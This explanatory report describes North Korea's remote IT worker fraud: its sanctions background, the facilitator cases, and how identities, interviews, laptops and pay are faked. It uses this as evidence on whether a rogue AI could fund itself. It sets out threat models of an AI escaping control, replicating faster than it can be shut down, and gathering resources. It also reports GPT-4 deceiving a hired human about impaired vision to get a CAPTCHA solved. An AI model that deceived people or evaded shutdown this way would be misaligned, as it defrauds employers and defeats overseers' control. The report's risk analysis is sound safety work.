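# North Korea's Remote IT Worker Schemes as Evidence on Whether a Rogue AI Could Earn Money and Gain Access

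## What are the North Korean schemes, and why are they cited in debates about AI?

North Korea places thousands of skilled technology workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, under invented, stolen or borrowed identities, and takes most of what they earn. Governments and security firms call them North Korean IT workers. They write and test software for clients who believe they have hired a freelancer in the United States, Japan or Eastern Europe. The workers answer to North Korean state bodies, several of which develop the country's missiles and nuclear weapons. They depend on facilitators, outsiders who lend a name, an address, a computer or a bank account, sometimes without knowing whom they are helping.

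The schemes are cited in debates about AI because some researchers worry that an AI system could operate outside anyone's control and fund itself. If people who hide their identities can earn a living through remote work, perhaps software could too. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how the schemes work.

### Sanctions and the move to remote work

Gerut (2025), in *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys*, traces the schemes to the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. The government was short of foreign currency, so it sent people abroad to earn it in construction, fishing and cigarette smuggling, and eventually in technology. In 2017 the UN Security Council restricted this labour through two resolutions. Resolution 2375 barred states from giving North Koreans new work permits without a UN committee's approval. Resolution 2397 required every state to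 send home, by 22 December 2019, the North Koreans earning income on its territory, whatever permits they held.

A North Korean programmer abroad is harder to detect than a construction worker, who needs a permit and works in plain view. Programmers can use borrowed freelance accounts to hide their names and nationality from clients, who then have no reason to think of sanctions. The country hosting the programmer still violates Resolution 2397, but an FBI spokesman told Gerut that the Chinese and Russian governments know about the workers and do not enforce the rules against them. Overseas IT workers also earn at least ten times as much as North Koreans in factories or on building sites abroad, according to the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022).

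CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, dates the start of the schemes to around 2017, and Fortune (2025) dates it to about 2018. Hyun-Seung Lee, who escaped North Korea about a decade before speaking to Gerut, knew people in an earlier version of the schemes, so those dates may mark when US investigators could first document them. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Yanbian Silverstar, nominally a Chinese technology firm but actually run by North Koreans. It had set up a Russian front company to get around the identity requirements of freelance job sites. A UN panel of experts first described the workers in 2019, and a year later it reported that hundreds of them in China were using freelance accounts in the names of people from other countries.

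The practice was already known when the three US agencies issued their advisory on 16 May 2022. The advisory laid out the whole scheme for employers, platforms and payment companies: which state bodies send the workers, how they rent or buy other people's accounts, which documents they forge, and what signs might give them away. It also described their daily work, most of which is unremarkable, such as building mobile games, dating apps, databases and currency exchanges. The agencies wrote that the workers "normally engage in IT work distinct from malicious cyber activity", although some have used the access that comes with a job to help North Korean hackers. For the comparison with AI, the most useful disclosure is probably that most of the wages come from doing the job.

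Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX Systems, told Gerut that the scheme took off when the Covid-19 pandemic brought a surge in remote work. The UN panel had found North Koreans on freelance sites before the pandemic, but the surge seems to have put far more ordinary company jobs within reach of someone the employer would never meet. CSIS finds that a substantial international response began only around 2024, partly because the early work looked so much like legitimate employment. When US enforcement tightened in the second half of that year, some of the workers turned their efforts to Europe. The practice was continuing in August 2026, when The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* relayed the findings of a year-long Wall Street Journal investigation.

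### Who runs the teams

The 313 General Bureau deploys most of North Korea's overseas IT workers. It is part of the Munitions Industry Department, the party body that controls research and production of nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Other workers serve the Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry, military units under the Ministry of Defence, or bodies such as the Education Commission's foreign trade office. The U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI describe a competitive track for recruits that runs from selected secondary schools into elite university programmes. They report that three leading universities alone have about 30,000 students of information and communications technology.

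These bodies send workers abroad in delegations, often through trading companies or fronts. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which pools eleven states' information on sanctions breaches, places delegations in at least eight countries between January 2024 and September 2025: China, Russia, Laos, Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania. China hosted the overwhelming majority, about 1,000 to 1,500 people. North Korea was also planning to send 40,000 labourers to Russia, including several IT delegations. Other workers do their foreign jobs from inside North Korea.

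Many of the workers abroad live in groups of four or five men. A manager sets their hours, and they have monthly earnings quotas to meet. A researcher who tracks the workers showed Gerut a message in which a boss reminded teams to work at least 14 hours a day, and files that the workers accidentally left open online show a six-day week. The men keep 10 to 30 per cent of their pay. According to Bada Nam of PSCORE, a South Korean organisation that works with refugees, those who miss their quotas face humiliation, beatings or a forced return to North Korea, where they and their families may be imprisoned. Nam regards the workers as victims of forced labour as well as perpetrators of fraud, and the US agencies also describe instances of forced labour.

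A placement also takes more people than the one named on the contract. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) describes a joint effort by several North Korean workers, companies based in China and a handful of Americans, some of whom keep employers' laptops running in their homes so that the work appears local. Some teams pass the programming itself to developers in India and Pakistan. One worker can also pose as several employees. Roger Grimes of the security company KnowBe4 told Gerut about a business that believed it had three employees, all of whom were one North Korean man using altered versions of the same photograph.

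It is hard to say whether any other state runs such a scheme. The US advisory, the monitoring team and CSIS name only North Korea, but they set out to cover only North Korea, so this is weak evidence that no other state does the same. North Korea does have an unusual combination of reasons to run one, since sanctions close off most of its legal exports of labour and it has trained programmers whose movements and wages it controls.

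### Why an AI would need an income

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) defines a rogue AI as one that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) instead emphasises systems that pursue goals against human interests. Control matters more to whether a rogue AI could earn money, because the AI has running costs whether its goals are malign or trivial. In this sense, an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools) is rogue once no person or organisation responsible for it controls it.

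At present somebody else covers those costs. An agent runs on computers and accounts that a sponsor pays for, and the sponsor can end it by cancelling them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what it would take to remove the sponsor, and begin with a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The left side is the revenue an agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side is its operating cost over the same period: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that meets the condition no longer needs a subsidy. However much money it has, though, whoever controls the machine or account it runs on can still shut it down. Qu and colleagues argue that to overcome this, the agent would have to set up new copies faster than others could take them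 down. Its income would pay for those copies.

A more general argument does not depend on survival. Money, computing power and access are useful for almost any goal, so a system that is good at reaching goals will tend to gather them. Researchers call this resource acquisition and treat it as one form of power seeking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) illustrates it with an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The agents scored points only for hiding or finding, yet the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers. The mathematical results behind the argument concern what tends to be optimal across a wide range of possible goals, and do not show that any particular model will look for paid work.

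The idea entered AI model testing in 2023 as "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI with this ability could make money, acquire computers, install working copies of itself on them and adjust when something went wrong, without human help. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, tested GPT-4 and Claude, then the leading models, on parts of this. Both models could navigate websites to obtain computing resources and set up basic servers. In a small early case of an AI recruiting what amounts to an unwitting facilitator, GPT-4 also got a hired human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, by claiming to have impaired vision.

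AI companies included this concern in their safety policies. According to Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, OpenAI classed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic had their own versions. This is now partly out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that past versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic policies listed autonomous replication, though it also cites the UK's AI Security Institute as evaluating self-replication.

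Some tests of AI self-replication don't measure whether a model can earn money. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, 11 of 32 AI systems produced a running copy of themselves, but "resource acquisition" there meant logging in to a machine that the researchers had supplied. Other evaluations check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, but not whether it can earn anything to put in it. Grey and Segerie included passing identity verification among the abilities that models still lacked in 2025. The North Korean workers are relevant because they have been getting past such checks, and getting paid, for years.

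### The argument from hidden workers to hidden software

Writing about rogue AI does mention North Korea, but the closest comparisons concern theft. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that rogue AIs could steal cryptocurrency and empty bank accounts much as North Korea does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes an unleashed AI borrowing the methods of rogue states, with North Korean hacking as the example. Theft is the obvious example because it brings in more money. The monitoring team counted at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers in 2024, while estimates for the IT workers run to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But a theft can succeed through a single security flaw, while a hidden employee has to pass as a particular person to colleagues and a payroll department for weeks or months.

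Qu and colleagues do count freelance work among the ways an agent might earn money, and they argue for it from existing agent software and payment tools. The pieces of an argument from the IT workers are therefore in print, but scattered. What follows is a reconstruction, and none of these authors should have to answer for it:

1. People who hide their identities obtain paid remote work at scale.
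2. Employers judge remote workers mainly by what passes over a network: documents, messages, calls and finished work.
3. An AI agent can produce the same signals and the same work.
4. So an AI agent outside human control could earn money and gain access in this way.

There is very good evidence that hidden workers get hired. The US agencies and the eleven governments of the monitoring team agree that it happens, and at least one large employer has confirmed it publicly. Nike told a US court that it had paid one such worker about $75,000 over five months. But the workers who succeed operate in teams, backed by a state and fronted by facilitators who have real faces and home addresses. There is much less evidence about what a lone applicant with no human help could do.

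There is also theoretical support for the claim about employers. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers markets in which the identity a buyer sees has no lasting tie to anyone who can be held to account. A seller there can exploit a good reputation, drop the name and return under another. The paper is about AI agents, but the US agencies had described human workers doing something similar four years earlier. One of their warning signs is a freelancer who asks a client to use an account in a different name after a platform closes the first one. The second premise needs the word "mainly" because employers post laptops to physical addresses, and some require a drug test. The North Korean teams meet these requirements by paying someone to be there in person, and an AI would have to do the same or find employers without such requirements.

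The North Korean cases are only indirect evidence on whether an AI agent can produce the signals and do the work, because humans did both. Direct evidence has to come from AI models. Even if models can do both, the schemes show only that an agent could earn money and gain access this way, not how often or how easily it would succeed. The success rate matters a great deal for an agent that must cover its own running costs. It would need to know how many applications it takes to get one job offer, and how long the pay lasts before somebody notices.

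## How does a false applicant get hired, appear to work locally and get paid?

In June 2021 Jin Sung-Il, a North Korean programmer living in northeast China, applied for a job building phone apps for a large American retailer, and he got it. US prosecutors allege that he applied as Pedro Ernesto Alonso de los Reyes, a Mexican citizen living in Sweden who had agreed to let Jin use his identity. The address Jin gave belonged to Erick Ntekereze Prince, a New Yorker who owned a staffing company and took part in the deception.

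The Justice Department's January 2025 indictment, *United States of America vs. Jin Sung-Il*, traces this job and several others held by the same group from the application to the transfer of the pay. Much of it is still allegation. By May 2026 a judge had sentenced Prince, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Jin was a fugitive, Alonso was in Dutch custody awaiting extradition, and Emanuel Ashtor, another American accused of hosting laptops, was awaiting trial. Where the record of Jin's job has little detail, other cases show how that stage usually works.

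### Identity and application

To appear eligible to work in the United States, Jin used Alonso's real name and, prosecutors say, a fake visa of a type meant for Canadian and Mexican professionals. Other workers steal identities or create composites, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes as mixing invented details with those of real people. The team also describes a forger in Pakistan who has supplied workers with passports, bank statements, utility bills and university diplomas since at least 2021.

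An employer who compares such papers with official records assumes that whoever presents a person's details is that person. Stolen details tend to pass this check because the history behind them is real. So the worker needs somebody's legal identity at this stage, but that person doesn't have to take part or even know about it.

Workers apply through ordinary channels, by answering job postings, bidding on freelance platforms or writing to recruiters. One group kept a collection of postings from companies it particularly wanted to enter. The employer looks at a CV and may also look at references or order a background check. In another Justice Department indictment, prosecutors allege that workers prepared for these checks by setting up websites for supposed past and present employers.

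Staffing firms weaken the checks further. Jin signed a job offer from a staffing company, then a confidentiality agreement with an IT company, then a promise to look after that IT company's laptop. The work was for the retailer, and the pay passed through Prince's own firm. With four companies involved, each could easily assume that another had vetted him. This seems to be common. Even a cybersecurity company discovered that it had employed nine North Korean workers, all through staffing agencies, according to The Wall Street Journal's *North Korea Infiltrates U.S. Remote Jobs* (2025).

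### Interview and employment papers

The indictment gives an interview date for only one application. On 12 October 2022 Pak Jin-Song, a colleague of Jin's, applied to a Miami cruise line as "Glaus Li". A recruiter at a staffing firm interviewed him eight days later, but the cruise line did not hire him.

The person in a video interview may be neither the person named on the CV nor the one who will do the work. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher who tracks the North Korean workers, told The Wall Street Journal that they hire technically skilled people to sit interviews for them. They began doing this after interviewers learned to spot AI-altered video. They also pay stand-ins to appear whenever an employer wants the camera on. In 2023, a worker based in Laos proposed using an American's freelance account and expected the American to handle conversations with clients, the Multilateral Sanctions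 Monitoring Team reports. The interview therefore usually requires a human, but that person can be anyone and can be almost anywhere.

American employers then have to complete Form I-9, on which someone certifies that they have examined the new employee's identity documents. This should be the hardest stage to fake from abroad, because someone has to look at an actual passport, but it depends on that person being honest. In October 2022 Jin allegedly got a job at a San Francisco technology company as "K. Bane", using a stolen American identity with a changed surname. The contract ran through Ashtor's company, Vali Tech, so Ashtor sent in the form. Prosecutors say he certified the passport as genuine, knowing it was fraudulent.

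### The laptop and the working day

On 24 June 2021 Jin told Prince that he had the retailer's job, at an expected salary of $120,000 a year. The IT company shipped a laptop four days later, and Prince received it the next day. In practice, employers treat a laptop's delivery to a home address as evidence that the employee lives there, though it is very weak evidence. The scheme therefore needs a real address in the right country and someone there to receive the laptop.

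That person also has to make the computer usable from abroad. Facilitators log in with details that the worker or the employer supplies, and install remote-access software without the employer's permission. In some cases they attach hardware that also allows remote access. The employer's security staff then see a company laptop connecting from the American home where it is kept, and wrongly assume that the person using it is there too.

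Hosting a second such laptop is not much more trouble than hosting one, which is how homes turn into laptop farms. The Wall Street Journal cites an estimate that several dozen people run them across the United States, typically with dozens of machines each. Upkeep takes time because connections drop and laptops need restarting. Prosecutors say Ashtor was still logging one of Jin's laptops on to the Wi-Fi at his own home in North Carolina in early 2024, more than a year after the hire.

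There is good evidence that the jobs depend on this upkeep, and that workers can lose them even if the employer never detects the false identity. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that when Polish police arrested the Ukrainian facilitator Oleksandr Didenko in 2024, workers lost jobs with at least two US companies because they could no longer reach the laptops he looked after.

Some laptops do leave the country. Jin had Prince forward one from a Connecticut financial institution to Dalian, China, and the group used it from there to enter the institution's internal network from November 2022 to March 2023. They connected through virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location. Keeping the laptop in the country is therefore convenient but not essential, at least with some employers, though in this case someone in New York still had to receive it first.

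### Pay and the route abroad

Prince's firm billed the staffing company about eight times between August 2021 and March 2022, for roughly $75,709 in total. That is close to eight months' pay at $120,000 a year, so the retailer's side seems to have treated Jin as a normal full-time developer throughout. A company paying an invoice looks for a registered business with a matching bank account, so the worker's own identity hardly matters at this stage. Prince then moved part of the money to an online payment account in Alonso's name, which both Alonso and Jin could use.

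Workers on an ordinary payroll need an account that will accept wages in the false name, or a facilitator willing to deposit them. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* explains that Didenko's customers avoided American bank branches by using money-transfer services. Payroll also creates tax records in the name of the identity's real owner. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) describes a victim who was denied unemployment benefits because an IT worker was using the same Social Security number. This is one of the few points where the deception affects someone with a strong reason to complain, though it may take a long time to do so.

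The last step is to get the money out. Prince and Ashtor allegedly sent most of it to payment accounts in the names of people who claimed to live in Dandong, on the North Korean border, and elsewhere. At least $677,440 went from one of these accounts to a Chinese bank. Banks and payment companies verify customers before opening an account, then assume that the person who passed the check is the one using it. A facilitator in Argentina exploited this by opening and maintaining more than 20 payment accounts for two workers. Most were in the names of Argentines paid for the use of their identities, and the facilitator helped with security questions and document checks as they came up.

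Payment companies close such accounts, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that closures have delayed or blocked some workers' wages. Workers are probably moving towards cryptocurrency, partly because of these closures. They have also begun to register their own companies in the United States, and have set up at least two since 2024. One won contracts with a Serbian firm and took payment at an American bank.

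### Christina Chapman

Chapman's laptop farm is the best documented, and her case is one of the largest of its kind that US prosecutors have brought. She was a former waitress and massage therapist in a small Minnesota town who had recently finished a coding course that had not led to work. In March 2020 a stranger on LinkedIn asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company that found jobs for overseas IT workers. She began the work around October 2020. In January 2021 she posted a tearful video from the travel trailer where she lived without running water or heat.

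The work became a full-time job for Chapman. She received the laptops, set them up for remote use, fixed problems, and labelled each with the employer's name and the associated identity. She also helped workers verify stolen identities and submitted their tax and employment forms. Employers paid the wages by direct deposit into her accounts or by paper cheque. She signed the cheques in the false names and passed on all the wages she received this way or by deposit. By 2023 she had moved into a four-bedroom house in Arizona. In one video she described starting work at 5:30 in the morning and not eating until nearly noon. Another showed at least ten open laptops running on racks behind her. At one point she had two assistants.

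FBI agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Over three years, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), Chapman had helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies, and the scheme had also defrauded two foreign businesses. The workers used 68 stolen American identities. Their employers included a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a carmaker. They also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success. Chapman had shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, many to Dandong.

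When prosecutors announced the charges in May 2024, they estimated the workers' revenue at $6.8 million or more, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). By the time Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, the estimate had risen to over $17.1 million, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme*. First estimates in these cases are probably best read as minimums.

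She earned $176,850, about 1 per cent of the $17.1 million. That is roughly $59,000 a year, or about $570 for each company deceived. Fortune (2025) reports that she charged the North Koreans this amount for her help, Gerut found the same figure for her fees in the prosecutors' sentencing memo, and The Wall Street Journal puts her total earnings at just under $177,000. In July 2025 Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison, ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 that was on its way to the workers, and imposed a separate judgment equal to her own income.

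What she knew is less clear. She told the FBI she didn't know that North Korea was involved, and The Wall Street Journal found no indication that she did. But she knew she was doing something illegal. In April 2022 she told a worker that she had done her best to copy his signature on a Form I-9. By August 2023 she was asking several of them to find somebody else to do the forms, writing, "I can go to FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents". Prosecutors said she deleted about ten online conversations with workers when she learned that the FBI was raiding her house.

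Chapman's share suggests that hiring someone with an address in the right country can cost very little compared with the wages the scheme earns through them. That price may rise. Chapman was poor when she received the offer, and her fee probably did not reflect the risk of eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors asked for a heavy sentence partly to deter others from accepting similar offers.

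### Other facilitators

Other facilitators took larger shares. The table sets Chapman beside four cases in which judges have passed sentence.

| Facilitator | Period | US companies affected | Proceeds of the scheme | Facilitator's pay | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | 309 | $17.1 million | $176,850 (about 1%) | 102 months |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | at least 4 | over $250,000 | $15,100 (about 6%) | 18 months |
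| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | at least 64, with others | over $943,069 | $89,000 (about 9%) | 18 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | over 100 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000 among six people (12 to 14%) | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 2021 to May 2024 | 40 | hundreds of thousands of dollars | unclear | 60 months |

The percentages only roughly indicate what a facilitator costs, because the facilitators did different jobs. Knoot hosted laptops at his homes in Nashville, and the companies addressed them to "Andrew M.", whose identity the group had stolen. His percentage is the closest indication of what hosting alone costs, though he served few workers. The companies later spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid in wages. Knoot's part ended when the FBI searched his home in August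 2023, and he then lied to investigators and destroyed evidence.

Prince did more for his 9 per cent. He offered American companies what he called "certified" IT workers, knowing that they were abroad and using false or stolen identities. Ashtor allegedly received over $40,000 from the same scheme, which would bring the two men's combined share to nearly 14 per cent. In the indictment, prosecutors counted work obtained from at least 64 companies but listed payments from only ten, about $866,255 in all. Many of the jobs may never have paid anything, or investigators may have been able to trace only some of the money. Either way, dividing the proceeds by 64 would not show what a typical job paid.

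Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, was closer to a manager. He went to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme, and met people including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He supervised at least five other facilitators, who together hosted hundreds of employers' computers. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, he and Zhenxing Wang, one of the hosts, also set up companies with no staff or business to make the workers look like employees of American firms. The companies' accounts received millions of dollars from the real employers. The facilitators kept about 14 per cent if the $5 million includes their share, or about 12 per cent if it doesn't.

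Didenko acted as a wholesaler, running a website from Kyiv where overseas workers could buy or rent identities. He managed as many as 871 identities. He also paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers at their homes, about 79 at one point. He wrote in messages that he believed he was helping North Koreans. The monitoring team counted at least 300 North Korean IT workers he supported, far more than one would expect from 40 victim companies. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, but that doesn't measure his income, so his share can't be compared with the others.

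The facilitators were also somewhat interchangeable. In 2023 workers grew frustrated with the operator of one of Didenko's laptop farms, in Virginia, and asked for a computer to go to Chapman's house instead, which looks much like a customer changing suppliers. Investigators treated the request as evidence that the two groups were connected.

Among those sentenced, prison terms follow the size of the scheme more closely than what the facilitator knew about North Korea. Kejia Wang knew he was working with North Koreans and got only six months more than Chapman, who apparently did not know. Prince and Knoot, whose schemes involved far smaller sums, got 18 months each. They were the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months, so the risk to facilitators is much more visible now than when Chapman was recruited.

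### Borrowed freelance accounts

Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said after Chapman's sentencing that North Korea can't succeed without willing Americans like her. That is a fair description of salaried jobs at American companies, but it fits freelance work less well, because freelancers often don't receive an employer's laptop or fill in a Form I-9. The platform verifies the account holder, and clients then judge by the account's history and demonstrations of skill. Both assume that the person who passed verification is still doing the work. A North Korean worker can therefore avoid verification by taking over an account that someone else has already verified.

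Some account owners knowingly lend their accounts for a share of the pay. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports a 2025 Japanese case in which the suspects provided driving-licence data so that a North Korean worker could open an account in their names on a freelance site. They kept about 10 per cent of the pay and sent the rest abroad. In an earlier Japanese case, a suspect won the orders himself and passed the work to a North Korean-linked company in China. He took about 100 million yen (some $714,000) in sales and sent on only about 30 million. He presumably had costs, and two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that someone who deals with the customers can keep a far larger share than someone who only lends a name.

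The largest market in borrowed accounts appears to be in Ukraine. Since 2023 North Korean workers seem to have used Ukrainian identities more than those of any country except the United States and China. The monitoring team suspects that the workers are counting on Western companies wanting to help Ukrainians after the Russian invasion. Individuals used to sell the accounts, but in 2024 organised networks of brokers began to replace them. The brokers also offer laptops, phone numbers and people willing to sell their identities. A standard package of accounts costs $120 to $160 on average, which is less than a day's wages for a developer earning $120,000 a year.

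The brokers look for people who urgently need money, many of whom may not know whom they are serving. In 2025 self-described business trainers began selling Ukrainians courses in "passive income" from renting out laptops. Some of the trainers' channels have thousands of followers. They tell students that the clients are "Chinese" and have trouble getting on to some websites, and that helping them breaks no law. The monitoring team says only that the clients may be North Korean. A person renting out a laptop on these terms has no obvious way to find out, so they would probably also not notice if the client were an AI agent.

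Someone who borrows an account may still need its owner, because platforms sometimes repeat their identity checks and the owner may have to appear again. Trainers therefore advise paying the owner monthly. Workers who can't get a verified account tend to look for clients in chat groups, which don't require verification. Brokers are also running short of Ukrainians, and have started to recruit in Poland and encourage outreach in the United States.

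The table below lists the stages that still required someone to be physically present in these cases, and how some jobs avoided that.

| Stage | What the person did | Where | How some jobs avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a verified account | Supplied documents and photographs, sometimes more than once | Wherever the owner of the identity lived | Forged documents, or clients found in unverified chat groups |
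| Interview and later camera checks | Appeared and spoke as the employee | Almost anywhere | Freelance clients who judged by account history and skill |
| US employment form | Signed on paper, or certified having seen the passport | United States | Freelance contracts |
| Delivery of the laptop | Took in the parcel | The address given to the employer | Freelance work on other computers |
| Daily connection | Set up remote access, kept the laptop running and fixed faults | A home or office in the expected country | Forwarding the laptop abroad |
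| Pay | Deposited cheques, or opened accounts that could receive wages | Mostly the employer's country | Money-transfer services and cryptocurrency |

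## How many workers are there, and how much do they earn?

North Korea probably earned between $350 million and $800 million from its IT workers in 2024, slightly less than in 2023, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). To judge whether one worker, or one AI agent, could live on such earnings, we also need to know how many people share the money, but the official figures for workers and revenue are hard to reconcile.

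### The official estimates

The MSMT cites unpublished information from a member state for its 2024 revenue figure and shows no calculation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the figure came from multiplying the number of workers by their wages, adding up traced payments or another method.

The number of workers is less certain. The MSMT estimates that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers abroad and another 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea. It places 1,000 to 1,500 of those abroad in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos, a few dozen at most in four African countries, and an unknown number in Cambodia. It calls these numbers conservative and says it has high confidence in them. That suggests it counted only people for whom it had good evidence, so the true number is probably higher.

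Earlier estimates were much higher. In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions until Russia blocked its renewal (Lowy Institute, *North Korea's overseas workers fund the regime*), estimated that North Korea had between 3,000 and 10,000 IT workers abroad. According to one MSMT member, there may have been 3,000 abroad and 1,000 in North Korea in 2021.

Some of the fall may be real. China sent groups of North Korean workers home throughout 2024, and North Korea has improved its internet connections so that more of them can do the same jobs from there. But one member state reported that the number of IT teams abroad was still rising, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce that had shrunk by a third or more since 2021. The MSMT takes the spread of estimates as a sign of how hard the workers are to count.

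In January 2026 US officials still estimated that about 2,000 North Korean IT workers were abroad, 1,500 of them in China, according to The Record's *More than 40 countries impacted by North Korea IT worker scams*. That estimate may already have been too low, because Russia was preparing to receive between 350 and 1,800 more IT workers during 2025. The upper figure would nearly double the number abroad.

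Other published revenue figures add little independent evidence. Gerut reports a UN estimate of up to $600 million a year, which comes from a separate body, but CSIS gives the same range as the MSMT. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts 2024 revenue at "nearly $800 million", which looks like the top of the MSMT's range. It omits the low estimate, which is less than half as large.

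### Quotas and the division of pay

The monitoring team puts the monthly quota at no less than $10,000 per worker. The best earners can bring in $100,000 a month. One manager in Russia set his workers targets ranging from $3,500 to $100,000, so managers evidently don't hold every worker to the $10,000 minimum.

The average is less certain, because the same $10,000 a month appears as a minimum, an average and a maximum. The MSMT says that workers abroad earn $10,000 a month on average, which is also the minimum quota, and cites two press articles for this. Maybe the typical worker just meets the quota, or maybe someone repeated the quota as an average. A year later, the MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) cited the team's earlier report for the statement that IT workers in Russia and China may earn "up to" $10,000. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK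 IT Worker Threat Report*, from 38 North, a publication that specialises in North Korea, gives typical earnings as $3,500 to $10,000, although in the MSMT's report the $3,500 is one manager's lowest target.

Hourly rates help show how hard the quota is to meet. The MSMT lists 35 contracts held by 13 workers of the Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation, which runs teams in two Chinese cities. The hourly rates range from $25 to $70, with a median of $35. At $35 an hour, a worker needs about 66 paid hours a week to earn $10,000 a month. The workers' 14-hour days are long enough for that, but few clients would pay one freelancer for 66 hours a week. The obvious solution is to hold two full-time contracts under two names, and several of the 13 workers had contracts under three or more names.

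Workers keep very little of this money. They generally have to hand about half their income to their organisation, and partners, superiors and the government may all take cuts. According to the MSMT, some keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent, less than the 10 to 30 per cent that Gerut found. Some have to pay the difference themselves when their earnings don't cover what they owe.

An IT worker who brings in $10,000 a month and keeps 5 to 10 per cent earns $500 to $1,000. This is still far more than other North Koreans earn abroad. A labourer in Russia brings in about $7,500 a year, and the state takes 80 to 90 per cent of it.

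The organisations spend their share on weapons, and on building projects and consumer goods at home. DTEX investigators traced $1.97 million in payments through Korea Ryonbong General Corp, a sanctioned defence company, between December 2025 and February 2026, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026). For the comparison with AI, the amount clients pay matters more than how North Korea divides it, because an AI agent would have its own costs but would not have to fund a ministry.

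### Why the figures don't match

At the MSMT's average wage of $120,000 a year, its estimated 1,450 to 3,200 workers would bring in $174 million to $384 million a year. Only the top of that range reaches the official revenue estimate.

Dividing revenue by the number of workers gives $109,000 to $552,000 per worker. The low end pairs the lowest revenue estimate with the most workers, and the high end pairs the highest revenue with the fewest. If the low estimates belong together, and the high ones do too, the result is $241,000 or $250,000. The official figures are therefore consistent if the average worker earns roughly twice the reported average, equivalent to holding two jobs at Jin Sung-Il's $120,000 salary all year.

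A larger workforce would close much of the gap. At $120,000 each, the 4,000 workers estimated for 2021 would earn $480 million, which is within the official range. The UN panel's 3,000 to 10,000 workers would earn between $360 million and $1.2 billion. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the revenue figure is for 2024 and the head count is for early 2025, after some teams had gone home. But to reach $800 million, North Korea would need almost 6,700 workers, more than twice the MSMT's highest count. A conservative count could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

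Workers hold several jobs each. In 2025, workers at Ryugyong Technology Company, part of the Munitions Industry Department, held jobs at more than eight companies under at least two false identities. Choe Kum Song, a worker in Laos, was employed by at least three US companies in June 2024. But the extra jobs raise the estimate of a worker's earnings only if the $10,000 a month is the pay from one job. It seems more likely to be a worker's total from all jobs, because managers set quotas per person.

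Counts of false identities can also overstate the number of workers. Mandiant, Google's security firm, found one worker using at least 12 false identities to look for work in late 2024. He used some of them only to vouch for the others.

Subcontracting to programmers in India and Pakistan, who aren't in any count of North Koreans, could raise revenue above what the counted workers could earn alone. North Korea gains less than the extra revenue, because these programmers have to be paid. Subcontracting within a team changes who appears to have earned the money, but not the total. In 2022 a worker in Laos became a senior leader at an American start-up, commissioned up to $250,000 of work on its behalf, and could give work to other North Koreans. Another worker in the same delegation earned over €200,000 from a European manufacturer in about a year. Some of this money may have paid for colleagues'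 work, so these figures may overstate what each worker earned individually.

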